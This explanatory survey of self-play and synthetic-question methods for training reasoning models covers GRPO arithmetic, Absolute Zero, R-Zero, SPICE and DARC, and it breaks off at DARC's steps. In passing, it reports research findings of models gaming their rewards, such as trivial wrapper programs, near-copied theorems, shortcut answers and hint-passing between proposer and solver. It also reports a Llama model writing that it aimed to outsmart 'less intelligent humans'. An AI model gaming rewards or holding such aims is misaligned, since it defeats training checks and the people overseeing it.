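# Self-play and synthetic questions for training reasoning models: how they work and how they compare

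## What does it mean to train a reasoning model on questions no person wrote?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before answering. Much of that ability comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts many questions, mostly in mathematics and programming, software checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. At first, developers took nearly all the questions from competition papers, textbooks and programming contests written by people. Several research groups now have machines write the questions. In one approach, a model produces a large problem set before training starts. In another, called adversarial self-play, a model writes problems for the model in training and is rewarded when the solver struggles.

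Because of the arithmetic of the training method, a model learns nothing from a large share of the questions it attempts. This helps explain why anyone would generate new questions when people have already collected hundreds of thousands of problems.

### One round of training

The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant. Such recipes usually relied on a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which answers people will prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a function that checks whether the answer is right. This training stage was small, with about 10,000 prompts, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as a precursor of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

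A round runs as follows.

1. The trainer takes a question with a known answer, for instance how many positive divisors 360 has.
2. The model writes several complete attempts, or rollouts, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. A verifier compares each final answer with 24 and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming question it would run the code against tests.
4. An update shifts the model's weights so that the text of the successful rollouts becomes more probable and the text of the failed ones less so.

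Real systems train on many questions at a time. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, draws 512 questions per round and generates 16 attempts at each, for a total of 8,192 attempts.

RLVR trains a model without showing it how to reason. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates worked solutions. Fine-tuning needs a question, a solution and an answer, while RLVR needs only the question and the answer. In ordinary RLVR, people still supply both.

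### How much the model learns from one question

The usual update rule is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older method, PPO, trains an extra network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an attempt should go. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout with the other rollouts on the same question. (In DeepSeekMath a learned reward model still did the scoring; in RLVR the verifier does it.) The comparison produces a number for each rollout, its advantage:

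$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group. Every token in the rollout gets the same advantage, and the update pushes the text up or down accordingly. With eight rollouts:

- **0 correct.** The mean is 0 and every reward equals it. All eight advantages are zero.
- **2 correct.** The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct rollout gets 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58.
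- **4 correct.** The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Correct rollouts get +1 and wrong ones −1.
- **8 correct.** The mean is 1 and every reward equals it. All eight advantages are zero again.

When all eight rollouts are correct or all eight are wrong, there are no successes and failures to compare. The formula gives 0/0 in both cases, which training code treats as zero, so the model learns nothing from those rollouts.

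In the two mixed cases, the individual advantages are a poor guide to the size of the update. They look bigger with two correct rollouts than with four, but their squares add up to eight both times, as *SCOPE* (2026) notes they must for any mixed group of eight. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the combined effect of the rollouts. If $k$ of the $G$ rollouts are correct, the update is the difference between the average direction that makes the correct rollouts more likely and the average direction that makes the wrong ones more likely, multiplied by $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. For eight rollouts, the multiplier is 0.43 with two correct and reaches its maximum of 0.5 with four.

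If the model solves a question with probability $p$, its reward on that question has variance $p(1-p)$, which is zero only when $p$ is 0 or 1 and peaks at $p = 0.5$. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) calls this quantity "learnability" and uses it to measure a question's difficulty. Many systems that generate questions aim for the peak, but the case for exactly 50% is weaker than it sounds. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) points out that $p(1-p)$ describes the signal from raw rewards, and that GRPO's division by the standard deviation flattens it to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A question that the model solves one time in ten has 36% of the peak value on the first measure and 60% on the second. Both formulas also describe a single update, so they are a poor guide to which questions will have helped most after a thousand. The result at the two ends is firmer, because the signal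 there is zero under either formula.

### Why suitable questions run short

Questions that a model almost always or almost never solves are common. If the model solves a question with probability $p$, a group of $G$ rollouts is unanimous, either all correct or all wrong, with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a group of eight, that probability is less than 1% when the model solves the question half the time and 66% when it solves it 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, which has 215,608 problems with 64 recorded attempts at each by Llama-3.1-8B. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would produce no update. Larger groups would not help with the 7.2% of problems that Llama solved on all 64 attempts or the 4.0% that it solved on none.

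The waste grows during training because, as the model improves, it begins to solve some of the useful questions every time. The DAPO team saw the number of such questions rise throughout their run, so they kept sampling until the batch held only questions that the model solved on some attempts but not others. When they added this step to their other changes, accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any single change they made. However, the model still has to attempt a question several times before anyone can tell that the question is useless.

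The number of problems is a poor measure of whether a developer has enough. DAPO's training set has only 17,000 questions, and in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which training on one example worked nearly as well as training on 7,500. Developers run short of questions at the right difficulty for a particular model at a particular point in its training. In *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stress that difficulty depends on both the question and the model: the same problem can be out of reach for one model, useful to another and already mastered by a third. Zhao and colleagues also predict that writing good problems by hand will become unsustainable as models improve. That may be right, but generating questions would be worthwhile even if it isn't,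 because a source of questions that kept pace with the solver would already save many wasted attempts.

The answers also have to be right. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses GRPO with a faulty checker and finds that the speed of learning depends on one minus the sum of two error rates, the share of right answers that the checker rejects and the share of wrong answers that it accepts. This factor is 0.8 when both rates are 10%, and when both are 50% it is zero and learning stops. Olympiad problems come with trustworthy answers, but a machine that invents a problem also needs a way to get the answer.

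### Four sources of questions

Questions for RLVR come from four kinds of sources, which differ in who or what writes the question, where the answer comes from, and whether the difficulty adapts to the solver's ability.

| Source | Who writes the questions | Where the answers come from | Does it adapt to the solver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated set | Mostly people | People | No, though a filter can drop questions that are too easy or too hard |
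| Question-synthesis pipeline | A language model, often starting from existing "seed" problems | A stronger "teacher" model, a vote among attempts, or tests | Usually not: the set is complete before training |
| Puzzle generator | A program | The program's own rule | Only through a difficulty setting |
| Adversarial self-play | A proposer, which trains alongside the solver | A code interpreter, or a vote among the solver's attempts | Yes, through the proposer's reward |

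Even a dataset drawn from human-written problems can contain questions that no person wrote in their final form. DAPO-Math-17K, the curated set used for DAPO, began as problems from the web and from competition sites. To make the answers easy to check, the team had a language model rewrite questions so that the answer became a whole number. For example, if the original answer had the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, the new version asks for $a+b+c$.

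Yu and colleagues group puzzle generators such as SynLogic with model-written data because both produce their questions before training. For RLVR, where the answers come from seems to matter more. A Sudoku program can check any completed grid against the rules, and it will be right unless it has a bug. When a language model writes a new olympiad problem, as in the PromptCoT 2.0 pipeline, there is no such guarantee, so someone or something else has to establish the answer.

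Adversarial self-play faces the same difficulty during training, when it must determine which answers are correct. In Absolute Zero, a Python interpreter computes the answers. In R-Zero, the solver attempts each question several times, and its most common answer becomes a pseudo-label, which training treats as correct. Li and colleagues conclude that self-play shifts the work of curation rather than eliminating it. People no longer select the questions, but they still choose the interpreter or voting rule that decides what counts as a right answer.

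### Where the ideas came from

The idea of one agent setting tasks for another predates reasoning models. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) split a single agent into two, Alice and Bob, in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*. Alice does something in a small simulated world, such as walking through a maze and flipping a switch, and then stops. Bob must either undo it or, after a reset, repeat it. If Alice takes time $t_A$ and Bob takes $t_B$, Bob's reward is $-\gamma t_B$ and Alice's is $\gamma \max(0, t_B - t_A)$, where $\gamma$ is a scaling constant. Alice gains when Bob is slow but loses when it is slow itself, so its best policy is to find the simplest task that Bob can't yet do. The tasks get harder as Bob improves, without anyone designing a curriculum. When the researchers replaced Alice with a random walker in a corridor of 25 positions, Bob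 did better at first but worse later, because random walks never gave it long journeys to practise.

In that design, Alice proposes a task by carrying it out, so a solution certainly exists, at least in environments that reset. This guarantee doesn't carry over to language, because a language model can write a question that has no answer.

AlphaZero showed how far self-play can go when the rules determine the result of every finished game. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave the program only the rules of the game and let it play itself, starting from random moves. It then played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a champion chess program, and lost none. Zhao and colleagues cite AlphaZero as a forebear of Absolute Zero, but there is no comparable rule for checking the answer to an arbitrary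 mathematics problem.

Question synthesis comes from a different line of work. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. They showed GPT-3 eight instructions at a time, six written by people and two by GPT-3, asked it for new ones, and discarded any that were too similar to an existing instruction. The pool grew to about 52,000 instructions, and they then trained GPT-3 on it by imitation, without reinforcement learning. GPT-3 was much better at writing sensible questions than at answering them correctly. When one of the researchers checked a sample of 200, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable responses.

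### How researchers measure the result

Four benchmarks recur in this literature.

- **AIME** is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a yearly contest whose answers are whole numbers. Each year has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth more than three percentage points.
- **MATH500** consists of 500 problems from the test portion of MATH, an older dataset of competition mathematics.
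- **LiveCodeBench**, from Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, collects programming problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and runs each submission against tests that the model has not seen. Every problem carries its release date, so testers can leave out those that a model may have met in training.
- **BBEH**, from Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, has 23 tasks that range from logical deduction to spatial reasoning and humour. Its headline score for top models is a harmonic mean, which a near-zero result on any one task drags down.

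Small models do badly on BBEH. In *ReSyn* (2026), an instruction-tuned model of about 7 billion parameters scored below a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Training on generated tasks raised accuracy to 14.29%, a relative gain of about 27% but only about three percentage points. Training and test problems can also be closely related. For example, *Beyond the First Error* (2025) trained on AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and tested on those from 2024.

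Scores usually come as pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of $k$ attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it: draw $n$ attempts at a problem, count the $c$ correct ones, compute

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and average over the problems. With two correct out of eight, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 79%. (DAPO's "avg@32" is something else, the mean accuracy over 32 repeats, and so a steadier estimate of pass@1.) The gap between the two ends can be wide. Chen and colleagues' model Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100.

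That gap matters particularly for RLVR because a rise in pass@1 may mean that the model can now solve problems it never could before, or only that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve one time in twenty. Li and colleagues take the second possibility seriously, and there is some reason to, since a GRPO update needs at least one correct rollout to reinforce.

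## How does a model set itself problems and check the answers?

A self-play system produces its own questions and answers as it trains, so its designers need a rule for judging questions and a source of correct answers. Absolute Zero and R-Zero, which several later papers build on or use as a baseline, differ on both. Absolute Zero's questions are about short Python programs, so an interpreter can produce the correct answers by running them. R-Zero's are math problems in ordinary language, so it samples several answers from the model and treats the most common one as correct.

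### Absolute Zero: questions about programs

Zhao and colleagues presented Absolute Zero at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. One language model both writes the tasks and solves them, and only the prompt determines which it does. The main experiments use two open models from Alibaba with about 7 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-7B and its programming version, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

Every task comes from a program, an input, and the output the program returns for that input. The system hides one of the three, and the solver has to recover it.

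- **Deduction** hides the output. The solver reads the program and the input and works out what the program would return.
- **Abduction** hides the input. The solver has to find an input that leads to the given output, often by trial and error.
- **Induction** hides the program. The solver sees some inputs with their outputs, plus a short description, and has to write a program that fits.

For a deduction or abduction task, the proposer sees six triplets from earlier rounds and must write a program unlike them, together with one input. Python then computes the output. For an induction task, the system gives the proposer a stored program, and the proposer writes ten varied inputs and a message to help the solver. Python again computes the outputs. The solver sees five of the ten input-output pairs, but its program must also be right on the other five. Otherwise the solver could pass by listing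 the visible answers in a chain of if-statements.

### One program's way through the loop

This program, slightly shortened, comes from an induction task that Zhao and colleagues print:

```python
def f(elements):
    s = sorted(elements)
    n = len(s)
    return sum(s[i] * (n - i) for i in range(n))
```

The program sorts a list of whole numbers, multiplies the smallest by the length of the list, the next by one less, and so on, then adds up the results. Induction tasks reuse stored programs, so this one must have entered the system earlier, as a deduction or abduction proposal. Suppose it arrived as a deduction task with the input [1, 2, 2, 3].

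1. Python runs the program and gets 1×4 + 2×3 + 2×2 + 3×1 = 17. A program that crashes or returns nothing fails here.
2. A filter looks for forbidden modules. The list includes modules for random numbers, for dates and times, and for starting other processes.
3. Python runs the program a second time and compares the outputs. If they differ, the task has no fixed answer to check against, and the system rejects it. Two runs can't prove that a program always behaves the same way, but Zhao and colleagues stopped at two to save computation.
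4. The triplet joins a store of valid tasks, the buffer, whatever reward it goes on to earn.
5. The model, now in the role of solver, attempts the task eight times. Say that six attempts give 17. The success rate is 0.75, and the proposer earns 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.
6. The solver trains on the task and earns 1 if its answer equals 17.

The same program makes a poor abduction task. If the solver knows only that the output is 17, it can answer [17], because the program returns the only element of a one-element list. The Python check accepts this answer because it runs the program on the solver's input and compares the outputs. It has to compare outputs because many inputs can produce the same one, but this lets shortcuts through. The proposer's reward gives some protection, because the proposer gets no reward for a task once the solver finds the shortcut every time.

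In the induction version, the proposer's message describes the whole calculation, so the solver has little left to infer. The solver still makes mistakes in its reasoning. It first multiplies by the wrong numbers, gets 10 where the supplied output is 20, and suggests that the supplied outputs may be wrong. Later it wrongly changes the 17 for [1, 2, 2, 3] to 13. But the program it submits is correct, and the reward depends only on the program.

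### The first task and the buffers

The proposer has no earlier triplets at the start, so Zhao and colleagues supply one, the identity function, which returns its input. The untrained model writes more triplets from this seed until it has 256, enough for four batches of 64 tasks, before training begins. The researchers report that the model could have started without the seed. They also tried starting from LeetCode programs. Coding scores rose faster at first but levelled off at about the same point, and mathematics scores ended up lower than when the model started from triplets it had written itself.

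During training, the buffers supply the examples in the proposer's prompt and the programs for induction tasks. If the proposer writes fewer than 64 valid tasks of some type in a round, old tasks from the buffers make up the difference.

### Rewards and updates in Absolute Zero

If $\bar r$ is the solver's success rate over the eight attempts, the proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

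The solver earns 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one in the proper format, and −1 for a badly formatted one. A proposal that fails the validity checks also counts as badly formatted.

Absolute Zero makes only one training attempt per task, apart from the eight that measure difficulty, so it can't use ordinary GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same question. Instead, it compares each reward with the average for the same role and task type, then divides the difference by the standard deviation for that group. With two roles and three task types, there are six averages, or baselines, and six standard deviations. Zhao and colleagues call this Task-Relative REINFORCE++ (TRR++), after REINFORCE++, an existing method that uses a single average for the whole batch.

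A single average would combine rewards that aren't comparable. Suppose solving deduction tasks earns 0.6 on average and proposing induction tasks earns 0.2, so the average over both is 0.4. A proposal that earned 0.3 would be above average for its kind, but the update would make it less likely. With separate baselines, the update would make it more likely.

Under TRR++, unlike GRPO, a correct answer to a question that the solver always gets right still has a positive advantage, because failures on other tasks pull the average reward below 1. Over many attempts the resulting updates cancel out, so the question adds noise but teaches the solver nothing. Giving the proposer zero reward for such a question is therefore as appropriate as it is under GRPO.

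### Which parts of Absolute Zero matter

In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time. The score is the mean of a coding average and a mathematics average.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 46.8 |
| Proposer not trained | 45.4 |
| No earlier triplets in the proposer's prompt | 43.8 |
| No induction tasks | 43.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 43.3 |

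Training the proposer, the part that makes the system adversarial, mattered least, and the variety of the tasks seems to matter more. Without the proposer's reward, the model still wrote its own tasks from examples in the buffer, and its score fell by only 1.4 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that proposer training helps but may not be the most critical component.

Several additions made no clear difference, including extra rewards for complex programs and for programs unlike earlier ones. In another experiment, the proposer had to build new programs out of old ones. It often wrote a wrapper that returned the old program's output unchanged, which met the requirement but made the problem no harder.

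Removing comments from the programs noticeably hurt performance, although Zhao and colleagues had expected it to make the tasks usefully harder. They suggest that comments let the proposer pass hints to the solver, which makes some otherwise impossible tasks solvable. They kept both the comments and global variables that sometimes give away the answer, because removing either lowered performance. So the proposer and solver cooperate to some extent, even though the proposer gets reward from the solver's failures.

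In one run, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, wrote while planning a task that it aimed to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", which Zhao and colleagues flag as a safety concern. The prompt had asked for a puzzle that would challenge a test subject, so the line may only be an exaggeration of the instructions. But no person reads the tasks before the model trains on them, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that such systems still need oversight.

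### R-Zero: problems in words, answers by vote

Python can't compute the answer to a geometry problem written in English. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the solver's own attempts, instead of an interpreter, to determine the answer. It starts with two copies of one base model, such as Qwen3-4B-Base, and makes one the proposer (called the "Challenger") and the other the solver. The copies take turns training, each against a frozen version of the other. Each iteration has three stages.

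1. **Train the proposer.** The prompt asks for a new competition problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The frozen solver answers each problem ten times, and the proposer's reward depends on how far the answers agree. This stage lasts five GRPO steps.
2. **Build a training set.** The proposer, now frozen, writes 8,000 candidate problems. The solver answers each one ten times, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. A problem stays in the set only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the pseudo-label.
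3. **Train the solver.** The solver trains for 15 GRPO steps on the problems that remain, earning 1 for an answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 for any other.

The next iteration starts with the updated pair. The main results come from three iterations, because performance declines if the process goes on for long.

If $\hat p$ is the share of the ten answers that match the most common one, the first part of the proposer's reward is

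$$r_{\text{uncertainty}} = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

The reward is 1 when half the answers agree and 0 when all of them do. With this reward alone, the proposer could find one good problem and write it over and over, so Huang and colleagues penalize repetition. They compare every pair of problems in a batch using BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many short runs of words two texts share, and group similar problems together. They then subtract from each problem's reward the fraction of the batch that its group makes up. If a quarter of the batch consists of near-copies of one problem, each copy loses 0.25, while a problem unlike any other loses almost nothing. A negative total counts as zero. BLEU compares only wording, so the same mathematics in different words could escape the penalty.

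### Agreement and correctness

Huang and colleagues call $\hat p$ the solver's "empirical accuracy", but it measures agreement among the solver's own answers. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 18, and the solver gives 24 six times, 18 three times and 30 once. Then $\hat p$ is 0.6. The proposer gets a reward of 0.8 before any penalty, the problem passes the filter, and 24 becomes the pseudo-label. The solver's training will then reward 24 and discourage 18. If an outside checker had compared the answers with the correct one, the success rate would have been 0.3, and training would have favoured 18.

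Low agreement is also hard to interpret. In Absolute Zero a correct answer always exists, so a low success rate means that the task is hard. In R-Zero the problem may instead be ambiguous or have no solution, which Huang and colleagues give as a reason for discarding problems on which fewer than three answers match. The filter can't catch a mistake that half the attempts share. It also discards problems with eight or more matching answers, where the vote would usually be most reliable. The vote is least reliable when the attempts differ, and GRPO learns most from those problems.

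Huang and colleagues checked how often the vote was right by comparing it with GPT-4o's answers on 200 problems from the first iteration. 79% of the pseudo-labels matched, and the share fell in later iterations as the problems got harder. A separate check against Gemini's answers gave 71% for the first iteration. Both models can make mistakes, so these figures are estimates, but they suggest that between a fifth and a third of the solver's training problems had wrong answers even in the first iteration.

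The theoretical case for aiming at 50% doesn't remove this difficulty. Huang and colleagues rely on an inequality from earlier work:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(S \,\|\, S^*) \;\geq\; \frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{2\beta^2}$$

The left side measures how far the current solver $S$ is from the best one attainable, $S^*$, and $\beta$ is a constant that sets the strength of the regularisation. The right side is largest at $\hat p = 0.5$, but it is only a lower bound, so the true distance could be greater at another value of $\hat p$. When the reward comes from a vote, the "best" solver is the one that agrees most with the pseudo-labels, whether or not they are correct.

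### What R-Zero's components contribute

Huang and colleagues tested the penalty and the filter on Qwen3-4B-Base. The mathematics average covers seven benchmarks, and the general average covers three, including BBEH.

| Version | Mathematics average | General average |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 49.07 | 31.15 |
| Without the repetition penalty | 45.76 | 28.73 |
| Without filtering | 47.35 | 26.69 |

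Removing the penalty lowered the mathematics score more than removing the filter did, though the filter mattered more elsewhere. These differences are approximate, because the paper reports two mathematics scores for the full system, 49.93 in the main results and 49.07 in the ablation. That gap of 0.86 is half the size of the filter's effect on mathematics, but much smaller than the penalty's effect or the filter's effect on the general average.

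Another comparison measured the effect of training the proposer. The base model scored 42.57 in mathematics. Training it on problems from an untrained proposer raised the score to 45.01, and training the proposer too raised it to 49.93. On three other base models, training the proposer added between 1.5 and 1.8 points. The version without the repetition penalty scored 45.76, barely more than the version with an untrained proposer, which suggests that training the proposer helps little if it keeps writing the same problem.

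Huang and colleagues also tried using a single model to both write and solve the problems, as Absolute Zero does. After one iteration, it averaged 47.31 in mathematics, compared with 48.06 for the pair of models, and only 63.4% of its pseudo-labels were correct, compared with 71.0%. They suspect that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself. Sharing one model between the roles is less risky in Absolute Zero because the answers come from Python, so overconfidence can't corrupt them.

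### Self-Questioning Language Models: voting for mathematics, tests for code

In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) use a single model as both proposer and solver, with a prompt that names the topic. They choose the method of checking to suit the subject. Programming solutions are run against tests, which is much easier than writing the solutions. Checking an arithmetic answer is about as much work as finding it, so they use a vote among the solver's answers instead. They considered letting the proposer answer its own question, but saw no reason to trust it over the solver when both are the same model.

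For arithmetic and algebra, the solver answers each question four times and earns a reward of 1 for giving the most common answer. The proposer earns 1 unless all four answers agree or all four differ. For programming, the proposer writes five tests along with each problem. The solver's reward is the fraction of the tests its program passes, and the proposer earns 1 if the program passes some of the tests but not all.

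These tests give weaker assurance than Absolute Zero's triplets. The language model writes the expected outputs instead of a program computing them, so a faulty test can make a problem look hard. If one of the five expected outputs is wrong, a correct solution passes only four tests. The solver then scores 0.8, and the proposer receives its full reward even though the problem is faulty.

The arithmetic questions grew harder during training. At the start the proposer wrote 563 + 247 − 189, and after 20 steps it wrote 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. Chen and colleagues report the solver's answer to the second question as 235. The correct value is about 235.69, but the solver rounded 3.69 down to 3. If the other attempts did the same, the vote would have marked 235 as correct. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without an outside reference, nothing corrects an error that the model makes consistently.

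Training with rewards based on the vote raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy on a test of linear equations from 44% to 60%. A control run that rewarded the solver only for formatting its answer correctly reached 55%, so most of that gain had little to do with the vote. On three-digit multiplication, accuracy rose from 79% to 95% with the vote but only to 83% in the control run, so the vote contributed more there.

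Chen and colleagues also varied how often the proposer trained. Compared with never updating it, updating it every five steps raised scores by 1.4 points in multiplication, 3.7 in linear equations and 4.8 in programming. Repeated runs of the same set-up typically differed by one or two points. In another experiment, the model wrote 6,400 arithmetic questions before training began, with instructions to vary the difficulty. These questions were less diverse than those the proposer wrote during training, and the solver learned less from them.

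### What difficulty should the proposer aim for?

In all three systems, then, training the proposer was worth between one and five points. The reward rules that produced these gains disagree about which questions are best, and other systems have added rules of their own. *SPICE* (2025), whose proposer works from documents, uses a smooth curve around a success rate of one half:

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{(p(1-p) - 0.25)^2}{0.02}\right)$$

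*ANCORA* (2026) considers $4p(1-p)$, the variance of the solver's reward scaled to peak at 1, but its main run uses a stricter rule that gives a reward of 1 if exactly one of the solver's attempts succeeds and 0 otherwise. The table shows the reward under each rule for a question with eight attempts. For R-Zero and Self-Questioning Language Models, the rate is the share of answers that match the most common one. For the others, it is the share that the verifier accepts.

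| Rule | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 7/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| R-Zero, before the repetition penalty | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Self-Questioning Language Models (voting) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *SPICE* | 0.37 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.37 |
| *ANCORA*, variance | 0.44 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.44 |
| *ANCORA*, exactly one success | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero gives the highest reward to tasks that the solver almost never solves, and a task solved 1/8 of the time receives seven times the reward of one solved 7/8 of the time. R-Zero gives the highest reward to tasks solved half the time and rewards success rates of 1/8 and 7/8 equally. The updates compare proposals with one another, so the order of the rewards matters more than their absolute size. Absolute Zero ranks a task solved 1/8 of the time above one solved half the time, while R-Zero ranks it below.

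The contrast is smaller than the table suggests, because the proposer can't choose the measured rate. It can only write a task with some underlying probability of success $p$, and if all eight attempts happen to fail, it earns nothing. Its average reward in Absolute Zero works out as

$$(1-p) - (1-p)^8,$$

which peaks at a success probability of about 26%. A task that the solver gets right 2% of the time has only a 15% chance of producing even one success in eight attempts, and its average reward is 0.13. A task at 50% averages about 0.5. So Absolute Zero's rule favours hard tasks but, on average, penalises those at the very edge of the possible.

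In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) compared the two targets directly by putting R-Zero's reward into Absolute Zero's code. Final validation accuracy fell by 2%. They infer that R-Zero's gains come from its other components, which is consistent with R-Zero's own ablations, where the repetition penalty was important. The experiment tests only the 50% target, since Python still determined which answers were right. Chae and colleagues also confirmed that Absolute Zero's original reward has the intended effect. They had the same models attempt 800 deduction questions from different points in training, and the later questions were harder.

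Harder questions aren't necessarily more useful. *CompassPlay* (2026) reran Absolute Zero with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, using three random seeds, and compared it with a single run that rewarded only the solver role. Rewarding the proposer for difficulty raised the coding average from 55.0 to 56.9. The mathematics average was 47.7 with the reward and 48.0 without it.

*CompassPlay* explains this by proposing that two tasks with the same success rate can exercise quite different skills. Its alternative reward uses gradients, the directions in which training on an example would shift the model's weights. For each task that the solver sometimes solves, the system computes the gradient for a correct solution and compares it with the average gradient for 32 mathematics problems with known solutions. The closer the two directions, the higher the proposer's reward. The tasks are still about programs. With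 this reward, the coding average rose to 58.4 and the mathematics average to 50.4. The coding gain was steady across seeds, but the mathematics scores varied by nearly three points from run to run, about the size of the mathematics gain. The method also no longer works without outside data, since someone has to supply the 32 solutions.

A proposer can exploit this reward too. In a second experiment, on theorem proving, the prompt showed the proposer a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the reward compared each new theorem's gradient with the gradient for that proof. The proposer learned to return the theorem almost unchanged, often with only the names altered. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies. The remedy, much like R-Zero's, was to multiply the reward by a measure of how much the new theorem's wording differs from the original's.

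## What changes when self-play draws on documents, human examples or games?

A model that writes its own questions can only rework what it already knows. *SPICE* attributes the plateaus in earlier systems to two consequences of this. If the model believes something false, the error can enter both the question and the answer, and training then reinforces it. The proposer and solver also know the same things, so the proposer struggles to find anything new to ask, and its questions become simpler and more repetitive. Absolute Zero uses Python as an outside check, but this works only for questions about programs. R-Zero has no outside check. Several groups have therefore added material from outside the model, including web documents, small sets of human questions, and games whose rules determine the winner.

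### SPICE: documents that only the proposer sees

SPICE, from Meta, uses one model as both proposer and solver, and draws on 20,000 web documents, half of them mathematical. The proposer reads a passage of up to about 6,000 tokens, then writes a question and takes the answer from the passage. The question can be multiple-choice or require a short answer, such as a number. The solver sees only the question.

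One passage gives the diameters of the Sun and Moon and the Earth's distance from the Sun. Early in training, the proposer generated a question whose answer was the Moon's diameter. Much later, it used the same passage to generate a question about an alien planet whose moon is the size of ours, orbits at 374,000 km and exactly covers a star the size of the Sun. To find the planet's distance from the star, the solver has to calculate 374,000 × 1,391,000 / 3,475, which is about 149.7 million km, and choose the option of 149.6 million km, the passage's figure for the Earth's distance from the Sun.

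The passage gives that number only for the Earth. The proposer invented the alien planet, and nothing checks that the number is the right answer to the new question. A discrepancy of less than 0.1% does no harm in a multiple-choice question, but if the solver had been asked for the exact figure, a correct calculation would have been marked wrong.

The solver's reward is the usual 1 or 0. The proposer's reward follows the smooth curve described earlier, based on eight attempts at its question, and a question in the wrong format earns −0.1.

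SPICE raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average over 11 mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks from 35.8 to 44.9. In the SPICE paper's own runs on the same model, Absolute Zero reached 40.7 and R-Zero reached 39.5. SPICE's gains on four base models ranged from 5.7 to 11.9 points.

In a separate experiment, removing the documents lowered the score from 43.9 to 40.7. The solver also improved less with documents but an untrained proposer. In another comparison, a fixed Qwen3-32B model wrote the questions. Although this model is eight times the size of the 4B model, the solver reached only 43.0, which suggests that an adaptive proposer can help more than a stronger one that never changes.

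The choice of documents affects what the solver learns. The solver averaged 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 in general reasoning with only the mathematical documents, and 44.4 and 37.0 with only the general ones.

SPICE's comparison of proposer rewards is less reliable. R-Zero's rule scored 43.6, which is 1.3 points below SPICE's own. The 40.7 listed for Absolute Zero's rule is probably the score of the complete Absolute Zero system, not a separate test of its reward, because the scores on all 11 benchmarks are identical to that system's in the main results.

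### DARC: training the proposer first

In *DARC*, Fan, Ye and Lin (2026) keep the documents but train the proposer and solver separately. They argue that when the two are trained together, the difficulty the proposer should aim for changes as the solver improves. For example, if the proposer's questions are slightly too hard, the reward pushes it towards easier ones. But if the solver meanwhile improves by more than the gap, the original questions are already too easy, and the proposer's update makes the new ones easier still.

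Fan and colleagues prove this for a simplified model in which ability and difficulty are single numbers. The proof covers only a single update that starts with questions already close to the 50% target, so it is better evidence for fluctuation around that target than for a breakdown. Fan and colleagues found fluctuation when they reran R-Zero. The fourth proposer's questions were easier than the third's for every solver they tested, and the fifth's were harder than the fourth's.

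DARC works in three steps.

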